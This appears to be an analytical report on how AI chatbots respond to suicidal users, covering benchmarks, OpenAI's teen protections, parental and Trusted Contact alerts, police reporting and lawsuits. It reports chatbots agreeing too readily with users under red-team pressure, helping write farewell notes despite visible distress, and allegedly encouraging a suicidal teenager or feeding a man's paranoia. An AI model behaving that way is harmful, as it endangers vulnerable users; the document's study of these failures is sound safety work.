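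The models could recognise many of the items they had omitted. The researchers showed 22 models one of their own replies that had missed an item, next to a reply that met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model identified the reply that met the item when told what to look for, but did not choose it as the better message to send when not told. Of the explanations about missing sources of help, 39.4% justified leaving them out. Some of these justifications may be right, since clinicians also disagree about how much danger calls for a referral. But models may be poor judges of such replies. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) found that three earlier models tended to rate clinicians' responses to suicidal thoughts too highly.

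Models do worse when the danger is less obvious. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis. But most would still help with a story about suicide or a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent, according to Axios. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a similar result from Mpathic, a company that leading AI labs pay. Mpathic tested six models in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians, and the models struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged over a long conversation.

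Rein and colleagues also asked trained testers to try to draw bad replies from a small Google model in long conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of 20 conversations, most often because the model agreed with the user too readily. The testers were trying to make the model fail, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary users have such conversations.

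### Referrals and alerts for teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts between July and September. The institute, which belongs to Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of media, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

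Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a referral. Testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what each reply contained:

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Named a crisis line, a specific professional or a general medical service | 77% | 74% |
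| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis line (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 77% |
| Named any of the three services (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 88% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the warranted referrals, but 94% of its replies told the user to talk to a trusted adult. That is good advice for many teenagers, but it is much less useful to someone whose parent is the problem, so the institute is right to want a phone number in the reply as well.

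The 26% also covers eating disorders, mania and other conditions. For suicide and self-harm alone, ChatGPT missed 12%, and the 88% it caught is still below the institute's 95% pass mark.

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six prompts, and OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute acknowledges this and says it did not calculate how often its reviewers agreed. Some of the larger changes are harder to dismiss. For example, the share of replies to depression prompts that named a crisis line fell from 63% to 3%.

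ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists thought none of them called for one. A teenager who sees the same crisis notice under a question about concentration may stop reading it.

OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's. The institute tested this by setting up more than a dozen new linked accounts and openly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on them for between a few minutes and an hour. No parent account received an alert. In longer tests, which ran for weeks, four alerts arrived. The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is.

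*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that two accounts need about three hours to finish linking and that much of the testing took place before then. This would explain the missing alerts equally well, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. The institute checked its records and found that some of the new accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but does not say how many accounts were in each group. The number matters because missing alerts on ten accounts with working links would be strong evidence of a fault, while missing alerts on only two would be weak evidence.

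OpenAI also told Fried that, in its own, larger dataset, ChatGPT gave users under 18 crisis line details more often during the period. That could be true without contradicting the institute's findings, because the total would rise if more teenagers wrote about distress or if ChatGPT showed the details to more people who didn't need them.

*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and from other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding gives the group a reason to be lenient toward those companies, so it casts little doubt on such a harsh verdict.

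### Safeguards in the app

Both the app and the model affect what a user sees. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's health chatbot two days after its launch in January 2026. They wrote 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts and ran 16 variations of each. A banner linking to the 988 Lifeline appeared for only four of the 14 descriptions.

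For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 variations, but in none of them after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. It appeared for only one of the six descriptions in which a patient with active suicidal thoughts had a method in mind.

The test measured only the banner, not the wording of the reply. Even without a banner, the chatbot told the patient with normal results to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had judged acceptable. The chatbot ran on a small GPT-5 model at the time, so the figures describe an early version, but they still show that a safeguard can depend on details its designers would not have chosen.

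For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues asked five models 30 questions about suicide in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the models' public websites and 100 times through the interface that software developers use. For the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave direct answers 4.6% of the time on the websites and 24.8% of the time through the developers' interface.

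DistressBench also accessed its models through developers' interfaces, so the responses it scored may differ from those people get in ChatGPT or Claude. They may be closer to the responses in a game or companion app that a small company has built on one of these models without adding safeguards.

Apps that advertise mental health support have done badly as well. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes a 2025 study of 29 chatbots, 24 of them mental health apps and five general models, according to Scienceline. The researchers sent each one a series of increasingly alarming messages based on a standard scale of suicide risk. By the researchers' criteria, none of the chatbots responded adequately, 15 were marginal, and 14 were inadequate. Most gave emergency numbers for the United States, and only just over half gave the right number even when given the user's location.

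The companies have probably updated many of these apps since, so the scores mainly describe older versions. A more recent assessment, *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* (2026), did not rate any app's crisis support as good either. The average score was 24.9 out of 65.

### OpenAI's own scores

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in its own tests, an updated version of GPT-5 followed the company's rules in 91% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI has since replaced both versions.

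OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* explains that the tests behind the 91% figure use conversations close to the worst case, usually very long ones that already contain bad replies from older models. Failures should be much rarer in ordinary use, so the figure does not mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply.

The pass mark is also low, because a polite reply that helps nobody could meet it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* calls the measure "not_unsafe". AI models do the grading, and a reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies forbid. A model that scores well may still do little to help, since most models tested on DistressBench did far better at avoiding harm than at reducing distress.

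OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts, and criticises earlier tests for concentrating on emergencies and using broad criteria. A month later, OpenAI tested a new model with the benchmark and with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

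### What counts as a pass

The tests disagree about what a chatbot should do:

| Test | Cases | Who judged | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues, published October 2026 | 718 conversations | Three AI models, checked against clinicians | Meeting the clinicians' items in the final reply |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, July to September 2026 | 201 prompts | Testers; psychiatrists chose the prompts | Naming a crisis line, professional or medical service |
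| Cantor and colleagues, March 2026 | 30 questions, 30,000 answers | An AI model, checked against people | No pass mark; they counted direct answers |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, January 2026 | 14 descriptions, 224 responses | The researchers | The crisis banner appearing |
| Wroclaw Medical University, published 2025 | 29 chatbots | The researchers | Right emergency number, advice to see a specialist, clear limits |
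| OpenAI, October 2025 | Long, difficult conversations | AI models | Breaking none of OpenAI's rules |

Tests often check whether a reply contains a referral, partly because people can agree on whether it does. In DistressBench, three clinicians agreed on 89.5% of the items about sources of help but only 75.1% of those about recognising distress, because the instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the distress or could just respond to it. When the clinicians rated the safety of each individual reply in a conversation, their agreement was barely better than chance, and the researchers dropped those ratings. Scores for something as vague as "good support" could easily depend on who marked the replies.

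But a model can score well on a test that counts referrals even if it gives them indiscriminately. Nearly every DistressBench conversation has an item on sources of help, and none is an ordinary chat about homework or recipes. A model that added the 988 number to every reply would lose no marks for false alarms and gain many for referrals. Of the tests above, only the institute's results show how often a chatbot gave a crisis referral that experts thought unnecessary.

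### One conversation under two standards

The studies of recorded calls faulted helpers for not asking about suicide, but most chatbot tests give little or no credit for asking. An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ.

Late one night, a woman writes to a chatbot that she has lost her job and that her family would be better off without her. One chatbot replies with sympathy, says that it is an AI and not a professional, and urges her to call 988. Another replies with the same sympathy and asks whether she has been thinking about suicide and whether she has done anything today to hurt herself. It does not give a number yet. On a list like those in DistressBench, with invented weights, they would score as follows:

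| Item | Weight | Reply with a number | Reply with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises her despair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shows compassion | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives a step to reduce her distress | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Names a crisis line | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Says it is not a clinician | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Avoids shaming her | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **60** | **50 (83%)** | **30 (50%)** |

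A supervisor at a 988 centre would probably prefer the questions, because helpers there must ask both. The first chatbot's reply includes neither, so it's unclear whether she needs a conversation or an ambulance.

Suppose she answers that she has thought about suicide all week but has done nothing today. The second chatbot helps her write to her sister, who agrees to stay the night, and she and the chatbot decide that she will call 988 if the thoughts get worse. That reply would earn 55 of the 60 points, losing five only for not saying that the chatbot isn't a clinician. So the same approach scores 50% or 92% depending on when the test stops.

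Most studies send the chatbot a single message written by a researcher, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review. Most of the longer conversations in DistressBench have three user messages, but clinicians wrote them in advance. If the chatbot asks a question, the user's next message won't answer it, so the chatbot gains nothing by asking. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) and Transluce instead simulate the user, who can at least respond to what the chatbot has just written.

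There is a reasonable case for giving the number. The woman might close the app after one message, and then only the first chatbot would have told her where to find a person. A helper who hears that a suicide attempt is under way can send an ambulance, but a chatbot can only tell the user to call one. One of the Wroclaw researchers thinks a chatbot should say outright that it cannot help and that the user should get professional help immediately, though that would be an abrupt way for a helper to end a call.

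I would not expect a chatbot to carry out a full risk assessment, but it should still ask the question once a user has hinted at suicide. The answer changes which service the chatbot should recommend and how urgently. Asking takes one sentence, so a reply can include both the question and the phone number.

ChatGPT for Teens, by contrast, now asks fewer questions. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the prompts that warranted a referral contained a question, often about whether the user was in physical danger at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. This drop did not affect the referral score, but the institute criticised it strongly.

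### Whether users follow a referral

The users in these tests are scripts, simulations or testers, so the tests cannot show whether a real user would contact a crisis line after a chatbot refers them to one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite one study in which people overtrusted medical advice from AI even when it was inaccurate, and another in which people misapplied advice even when it was correct. These findings are only indirect evidence of what someone who is suicidal would do with a crisis line's phone number.

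The tests don't report what share of users contact a crisis line after a chatbot gives them the number, and that figure could matter more than the ones they do report. Suppose a chatbot gives the number to 77% of the users who need it, and one in ten of those users contacts the line. Out of 1,000 users in need, 77 reach a helper. If the chatbot gave the number to 95% of them, 95 would reach a helper. If it still gave the number to 77% but persuaded two in ten of those to make contact, 154 would. The one in ten is invented, but if the real figure is close to that low, companies should spend at least as much effort on how a chatbot makes a referral as on how often it makes one.

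Counting how many users tap a link to a crisis line would not show a company how many went on to talk to someone, and a log of who tapped would be sensitive. It would be safer to work with a crisis text line. The chatbot could show half of its users only the line's number and offer the other half help with writing a first message, giving each group a different keyword to send. The line would then count how many texts arrived with each keyword and how many of those people went on to talk to a helper. It could share these totals with the company without revealing who had written.

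## What AI companies do when a user may be in danger

Giving someone a crisis line number leaves the next step to them. Since 2025, OpenAI has gone further for some users by alerting a parent or a friend. It also reports some users to the police, though mainly to protect other people. This kind of escalation had already been tried on social media, where two early systems ran into problems that AI companies now face.

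### Two precedents on social media

In October 2014 the Samaritans in Britain released Samaritans Radar, a free app that scanned the public tweets of everyone its user followed. If a tweet contained a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone", the app emailed the user and suggested how to respond. The people who wrote the tweets had not agreed to this, and the app did not notify them. Critics pointed out that a bully or an abusive former partner could use it to learn when someone was at their lowest. The Samaritans suspended the app after nine days and closed it for good the following March.

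Facebook began using software to look for suicidal users in 2017. The software read posts, live videos and the comments below them, since a comment like "Are you OK?" may mean a friend is worried. Trained staff reviewed what it flagged. If they thought someone was in imminent danger, they contacted the local emergency services, and police might visit the person's home for a welfare check. In November 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the system had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people. That figure does not show how many were in danger or how many resented the visit. Users could not opt out, and Facebook did not run the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter.

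Facebook's system, which could send the police, survived, while the Samaritans' Radar did not. One reason may be that Facebook's alerts went only to trained staff and emergency services, while anyone with a Twitter account could receive an alert from Radar. The Samaritans also had more to lose, because people confide in them expecting confidentiality.

### OpenAI's rule on suicide and the police

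OpenAI began with a narrower rule than Facebook's. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but was not reporting self-harm cases because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". ChatGPT would give a suicidal adult a crisis line number, but OpenAI would not send anyone to help.

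Three weeks later the company planned an exception for minors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents. If it could not reach them and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities. Altman had already suggested the idea in an interview, but ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that he did not know which authorities OpenAI would contact or what information it might share to help find someone. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working out the procedure.

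OpenAI's rule against reporting suicidal adult users to the police still seems to stand. In April 2026, the company restated that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. For self-harm, it mentioned only crisis resources, professionals, loved ones and, in the most serious cases, telling the user to get emergency help. This is consistent with the 2025 rule. OpenAI originally wrote that it was "currently" not reporting these cases, and it does not appear to have repealed or reaffirmed the rule since.

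The policy for teenagers is less clear. OpenAI's family guide, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, tells parents to call the emergency services if their child is in immediate danger. It does not mention OpenAI calling them, so parents cannot tell from it whether Altman's plan took effect.

Even for adults, the rule covers only reports that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. If a worried relative calls the police, the police can still send OpenAI an emergency request for the user's data. A user who threatens both themselves and someone else would presumably fall under the rule about harm to others.

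### More than 200 reports to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company presents these reports as a way to disrupt violent plots. It has not published how many led to an arrest, which countries they concerned or how the total compares with earlier quarters.

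One of the two news stories OpenAI cited in support concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over what he typed without ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or he was answering its questions. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so OpenAI must have reported him by June, before the quarter the figure covers.

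Changing the self-harm rule could turn a small reporting programme into a very large one, even with a high threshold. Two hundred reports a quarter is about 15 a week. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reporting only one in 1,000 of them would mean 1,200 reports a week, about 80 times as many.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing how many reports it makes to the police in each country, or the error rate of its age-estimation software. Crisis lines have also been slow to publish their dispatch numbers, but OpenAI can still publish these figures before it has years of unexplained totals.

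### Alerts to parents

Parents can receive alerts if they and their teenager both agree to link their ChatGPT accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and push notification, unless the parent has opted out. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported at the launch that alerts could arrive hours after the software flagged a conversation.

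OpenAI accepted from the beginning that some alerts would be false alarms and argued that alerting a parent was better than staying silent. That is reasonable if the parent is kind and the child only has to answer an awkward question. It is less reasonable if the teenager was writing about that parent, or if the conversation would lead the parent to ask about something else, such as the child's sexuality. The alert names the type of concern but does not include the conversation, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

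OpenAI has since added other reasons for alerting parents. In July 2026 it began telling them when it had deactivated a teenager's account over violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In August it added alerts about eating disorders (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Each added alert can help parents respond to a problem they had missed, but teenagers may also avoid the subject so that they don't trigger it.

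A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent. This is a sensible compromise, since the parent at least learns that the alerts have stopped. The alerts also end when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18. Someone in danger the week before that birthday is probably still in danger the week after, but must then set up a different feature to get similar protection.

ChatGPT's alerts to parents do not always arrive, according to tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute that OpenAI disputes (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). When ChatGPT for Teens launched, Torney and Radesky had welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors but asked for evidence that its protections worked (*What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*).

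### Trusted Contact, step by step

Adults can choose who hears about them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the following steps:

1. The user opens the settings and names one adult. The feature is optional and works only on personal accounts, not on those an employer or university provides.
2. The contact receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. Nothing happens unless they do.
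3. Software looks for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to start.
5. Trained reviewers read the conversation. OpenAI tries to finish this review in under an hour.
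6. If the reviewers think the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or the app. It states that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in. It does not quote the conversation.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI does not say whether a user can stop the alert by removing the contact after seeing the notice in step 4.

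The feature avoids the main fault of Samaritans Radar because users choose who gets an alert about what they write. It also resembles an advance directive, with the advantage that OpenAI's software can look up the contact immediately.

The design also does well to tell the user before a reviewer reads anything. One caller in the Trans Lifeline interviews didn't know a helper had sent someone until the sirens started, whereas a ChatGPT user gets a warning and a chance to call their trusted contact first. OpenAI promises that if no notice appears, nobody will review the conversation or alert the contact. This promise presumably covers only Trusted Contact, since staff may read chats for other reasons, such as investigating abuse. Some users may also learn from the notice what not to write next time.

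Leaving out the conversation protects the user's privacy but gives the contact little information. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not expected to act as counsellors or crisis responders. In the alert, OpenAI advises them to call the emergency services or a crisis line if they fear for the user's immediate safety. So a conversation that OpenAI itself would not report to the police can still lead to a police visit, requested by someone who may know very little about the situation.

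In Gould and colleagues' study of crisis line calls about someone else, emergency services became involved much more often when the helper could not tell whether a suicide attempt was under way than when the helper could rule one out. A friend who receives an alert and cannot reach the user by phone cannot tell either, so alerts might also lead to emergency services becoming involved. The comparison is rough, because the callers in the study were already worried enough to ring a crisis line.

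OpenAI also warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. An hour is slow for someone who has already begun a suicide attempt, even if it is fast for reading a conversation and finding a friend's number. By comparison, people who call 988 wait well under a minute on average to reach a helper.

### Setting it up before a crisis

Trusted Contact only helps people who have chosen to use it in advance. NPR tried to find out how ChatGPT tells users about the feature. The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, had never seen a notice about it, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague then opened a new account by phone, and the setup did not mention it. When she asked about the feature aloud, ChatGPT suggested that she might be thinking of another app.

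OpenAI told NPR that its Trusted Contact feature was not yet available in voice conversations. In typed conversations, ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

Suggesting it only then loses much of the benefit of deciding in advance. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that ideally the company would offer the feature to all users before any emergency. It could ask during account setup, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. Some users would skip the question, but they would still know the option existed.

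Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, tried the feature and found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder for someone very upset. Her organisation had held focus groups with people who had survived suicide attempts or were struggling with suicidal thoughts, and the participants wanted a way to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. They already attended peer support groups, however, so they had some practice in telling others.

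Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about people who have never told anyone. Many people who are seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden, and a prompt from a chatbot may not persuade them to name a friend. A clinician can take the time to help a patient work out who would be a good choice. Lockman still thought the feature could give some people another way to reach human support.

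### The false alarm arithmetic

Most people the software flags will not be in immediate danger, even if it is very accurate. In the first section's example, a detector screening a million users produced 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 false ones.

A user can show signs of intent without being about to act. Suppose 1,500 of the million users show signs of intent but only 15 are in immediate danger, and a second detector looks just for those 15. If it also catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will produce 13 or 14 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so about one flag in 740 will be correct.

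Human reviewers can improve these odds. In the table below, they approve 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. All the error rates are invented.

| Per million users | Looking for suicidal intent | Looking for immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| People the detector should find | 1,500 | 15 |
| Correct flags | 1,350 | 13.5 |
| False flags | 9,985 | 10,000 |
| Flags that are right before review | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 740 |
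| Correct flags that reviewers approve | 1,215 | 12 |
| False flags that reviewers approve | 499 | 500 |
| Alerts that are right after review | About 7 in 10 | About 1 in 42 |

On these numbers, more than half of the alerts about suicidal intent that pass review would be right, which may be good enough for asking a friend to check in. But 41 out of 42 alerts about immediate danger would still be wrong. For half of those to be right, reviewers could approve only about one in every 820 false flags. This is a strong reason not to send police on the basis of a flag and a quick reading, whatever one thinks about consent.

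Reviewers are probably good at correcting mistakes about context, because someone who reads the whole conversation can see that a user was writing a novel, quoting a song or describing a crisis from ten years ago. They will find it much harder to judge which of two sincere, despairing people will act tonight. Crisis line helpers find that hard even though they can ask questions, and OpenAI does not describe its reviewers as speaking to the user.

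The false flags that reach reviewers may also be unusually convincing, because the software has already failed to screen them out. If so, 5% is too low an estimate of the error rate. Reviewers cannot help the 150 people, out of 1,500, whom the software missed in this example. With Trusted Contact, ChatGPT shows its notice before a reviewer rejects a flag, so a novelist still learns that the software flagged her as possibly suicidal, even if her friend never hears anything.

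A detector this inaccurate would also produce about 9 million flags a week if it screened ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. Reading them at five minutes each would take nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. If only 1% of users had a trusted contact, and they were flagged at the same rate as everyone else, OpenAI would still need about 190 reviewers. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so its software must flag a far smaller share of users, or very few users must have added a trusted contact.

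Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. The company could hire more reviewers or set the software to flag fewer people. Flagging fewer people is cheaper, but it would miss more of the people the software is meant to help.

### Lawsuits and deaths

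Much of the pressure to escalate comes from families. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards before his death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has denied the allegations. The company introduced parental alerts about a month after the lawsuit.

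At least two US lawsuits fault OpenAI for failing to alert the authorities, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. One is the Raine case. Another concerns a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT convinced him that she was plotting against him. In May 2026 a mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Several states then subpoenaed the company about users' safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, published in June 2026.

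The most damaging case for OpenAI's rule on contacting the police began in June 2025, when its software flagged an account and staff banned it without telling the police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police allege the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, before dying by suicide. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026).

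About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account and some had wanted to contact the police, according to Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is the law firm that represents the Raine family, so it has an interest in how the decision looks. Edelson also quotes OpenAI's defence that too many police reports could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Trans Lifeline makes much the same argument about crisis lines.

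In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, wrote that reviewers had found no credible and imminent planning. She wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria for reporting accounts, which no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have reported this account under the new criteria. O'Leary also wrote that the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the name. The Next Web (2026) noted that the changes are voluntary and that the company can reverse them at any time.

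Hindsight makes the 2025 decision hard to judge fairly. The reviewers may have seen many similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone, and under the looser criteria OpenAI would report some of those people too. OpenAI has not published how many.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting also gives OpenAI little reason to report suicidal adults to the police. The victims of a shooting have not accepted any risk, and even the Samaritans will call the emergency services without a caller's consent when someone else is in danger. A company can readily report threats to others and still ask suicidal users whom they want it to contact.

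NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, confided for months in a ChatGPT persona she called Harry. She died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist learned how serious things had been only later, from a log of nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT had recommended 988, but nobody knows whether she contacted it. Her parents chose not to sue, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, is instead campaigning for the industry to change.

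An alert might have told Rottenberg's parents or friend about the suicidal thoughts she was hiding from them. But Trusted Contact would have required her to name one of them. She might have agreed to do so if ChatGPT had asked before she became ill. Help would have been more likely to reach her if ChatGPT could have alerted someone she had not chosen, but if users knew this could happen, some might hide their suicidal thoughts from the chatbot too. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If she is right, some users would be better off without such a confidant.

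Lawsuits draw companies' attention to the risks of doing too little more than the risks of doing too much. When a user dies, the family may find a long record of what the company could have known. A user who stops mentioning suicide for fear of an alert leaves no such record, and nobody is likely to sue. Someone harmed by an unwanted police visit could sue, but OpenAI's rule has so far kept such cases rare.

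### What the law requires and what competitors do

State laws mostly require companies to refer users to crisis services, not to alert anyone. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to publish their procedure for responding to suicidal users, which must include referring them to a crisis service. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Legislators had companion apps in mind, and companies can argue about how far the laws apply to general chatbots.

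As enacted, California's SB 243 does not require companies to notify parents or authorities, although ConsumerAffairs described it as requiring this in some cases. A company can therefore comply by showing a crisis line number, and the law does not require it to find out whether the user called.

California will require a yearly count of crisis referrals, which may lead people to assume that more referrals are better. The state would learn more from the share of referrals that experts would consider warranted, but estimating that share would require reading a sample of conversations.

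Other companies seem to have published less about escalation. Meta, like OpenAI, sends some alerts to parents. In late 2025, Anthropic introduced a banner that shows Claude users where to find human support when software detects a possible risk of suicide. The banner only refers users to support, so a mistake does them very little harm. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025. This avoids the question of whom to alert, but it sends distressed teenagers elsewhere, possibly to a product with fewer safeguards.

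### Company alerts beside a crisis line

OpenAI's escalations and a crisis line's dispatch differ in more than who arrives at the door:

| | 988 dispatch | Trusted Contact | Parental alert | OpenAI's report to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Imminent risk of suicide | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm, and some other reasons | Imminent, credible risk to others |
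| Consent | Sought, but not required | Given in advance | Teenager agrees to link accounts | None |
| Notice to the person | Varies | Before human review | OpenAI describes none | OpenAI describes none |
| Finding the person | Caller's answers, or a trace through 911 | Contact may know where they live | Parent usually knows | Account details and police work |
| Human in the conversation | Helper | None | None | None |
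| Check that help arrived | Required, though often not achieved | OpenAI describes none | OpenAI describes none | OpenAI has published no outcomes |

Trusted Contact handles consent and notice better than a crisis line does. Most people who call 988 have never had a chance to decide calmly whom it should send, and many do not know that it can send anyone. The contact may also be able to find the user without tracing, since a friend often knows the address and may have a key.

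Once a conversation becomes dangerous, a crisis line does better than OpenAI's system. The helper can ask whether the caller has done anything to hurt themselves today and change the plan based on the answer. If the caller agrees to let their brother come over, the helper can stay on the line until he arrives. OpenAI's reviewer reads what the user has already written and messages the user's contact. ChatGPT keeps talking to the user in the meantime, so nobody speaks to both the user and the contact.

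Suppose the woman who lost her job, in the previous section's example, had named her sister as her trusted contact. She writes to ChatGPT at one in the morning, and a reviewer approves the alert 50 minutes later. Her sister is asleep with her phone on silent. A helper at 988 who could not reach the sister would know it and could suggest someone else, but Trusted Contact allows only one person. OpenAI could ask the contact to confirm that they had read the alert, and let the user name a second person to alert if the first did not confirm. It could make both changes without sharing any more of the conversation.
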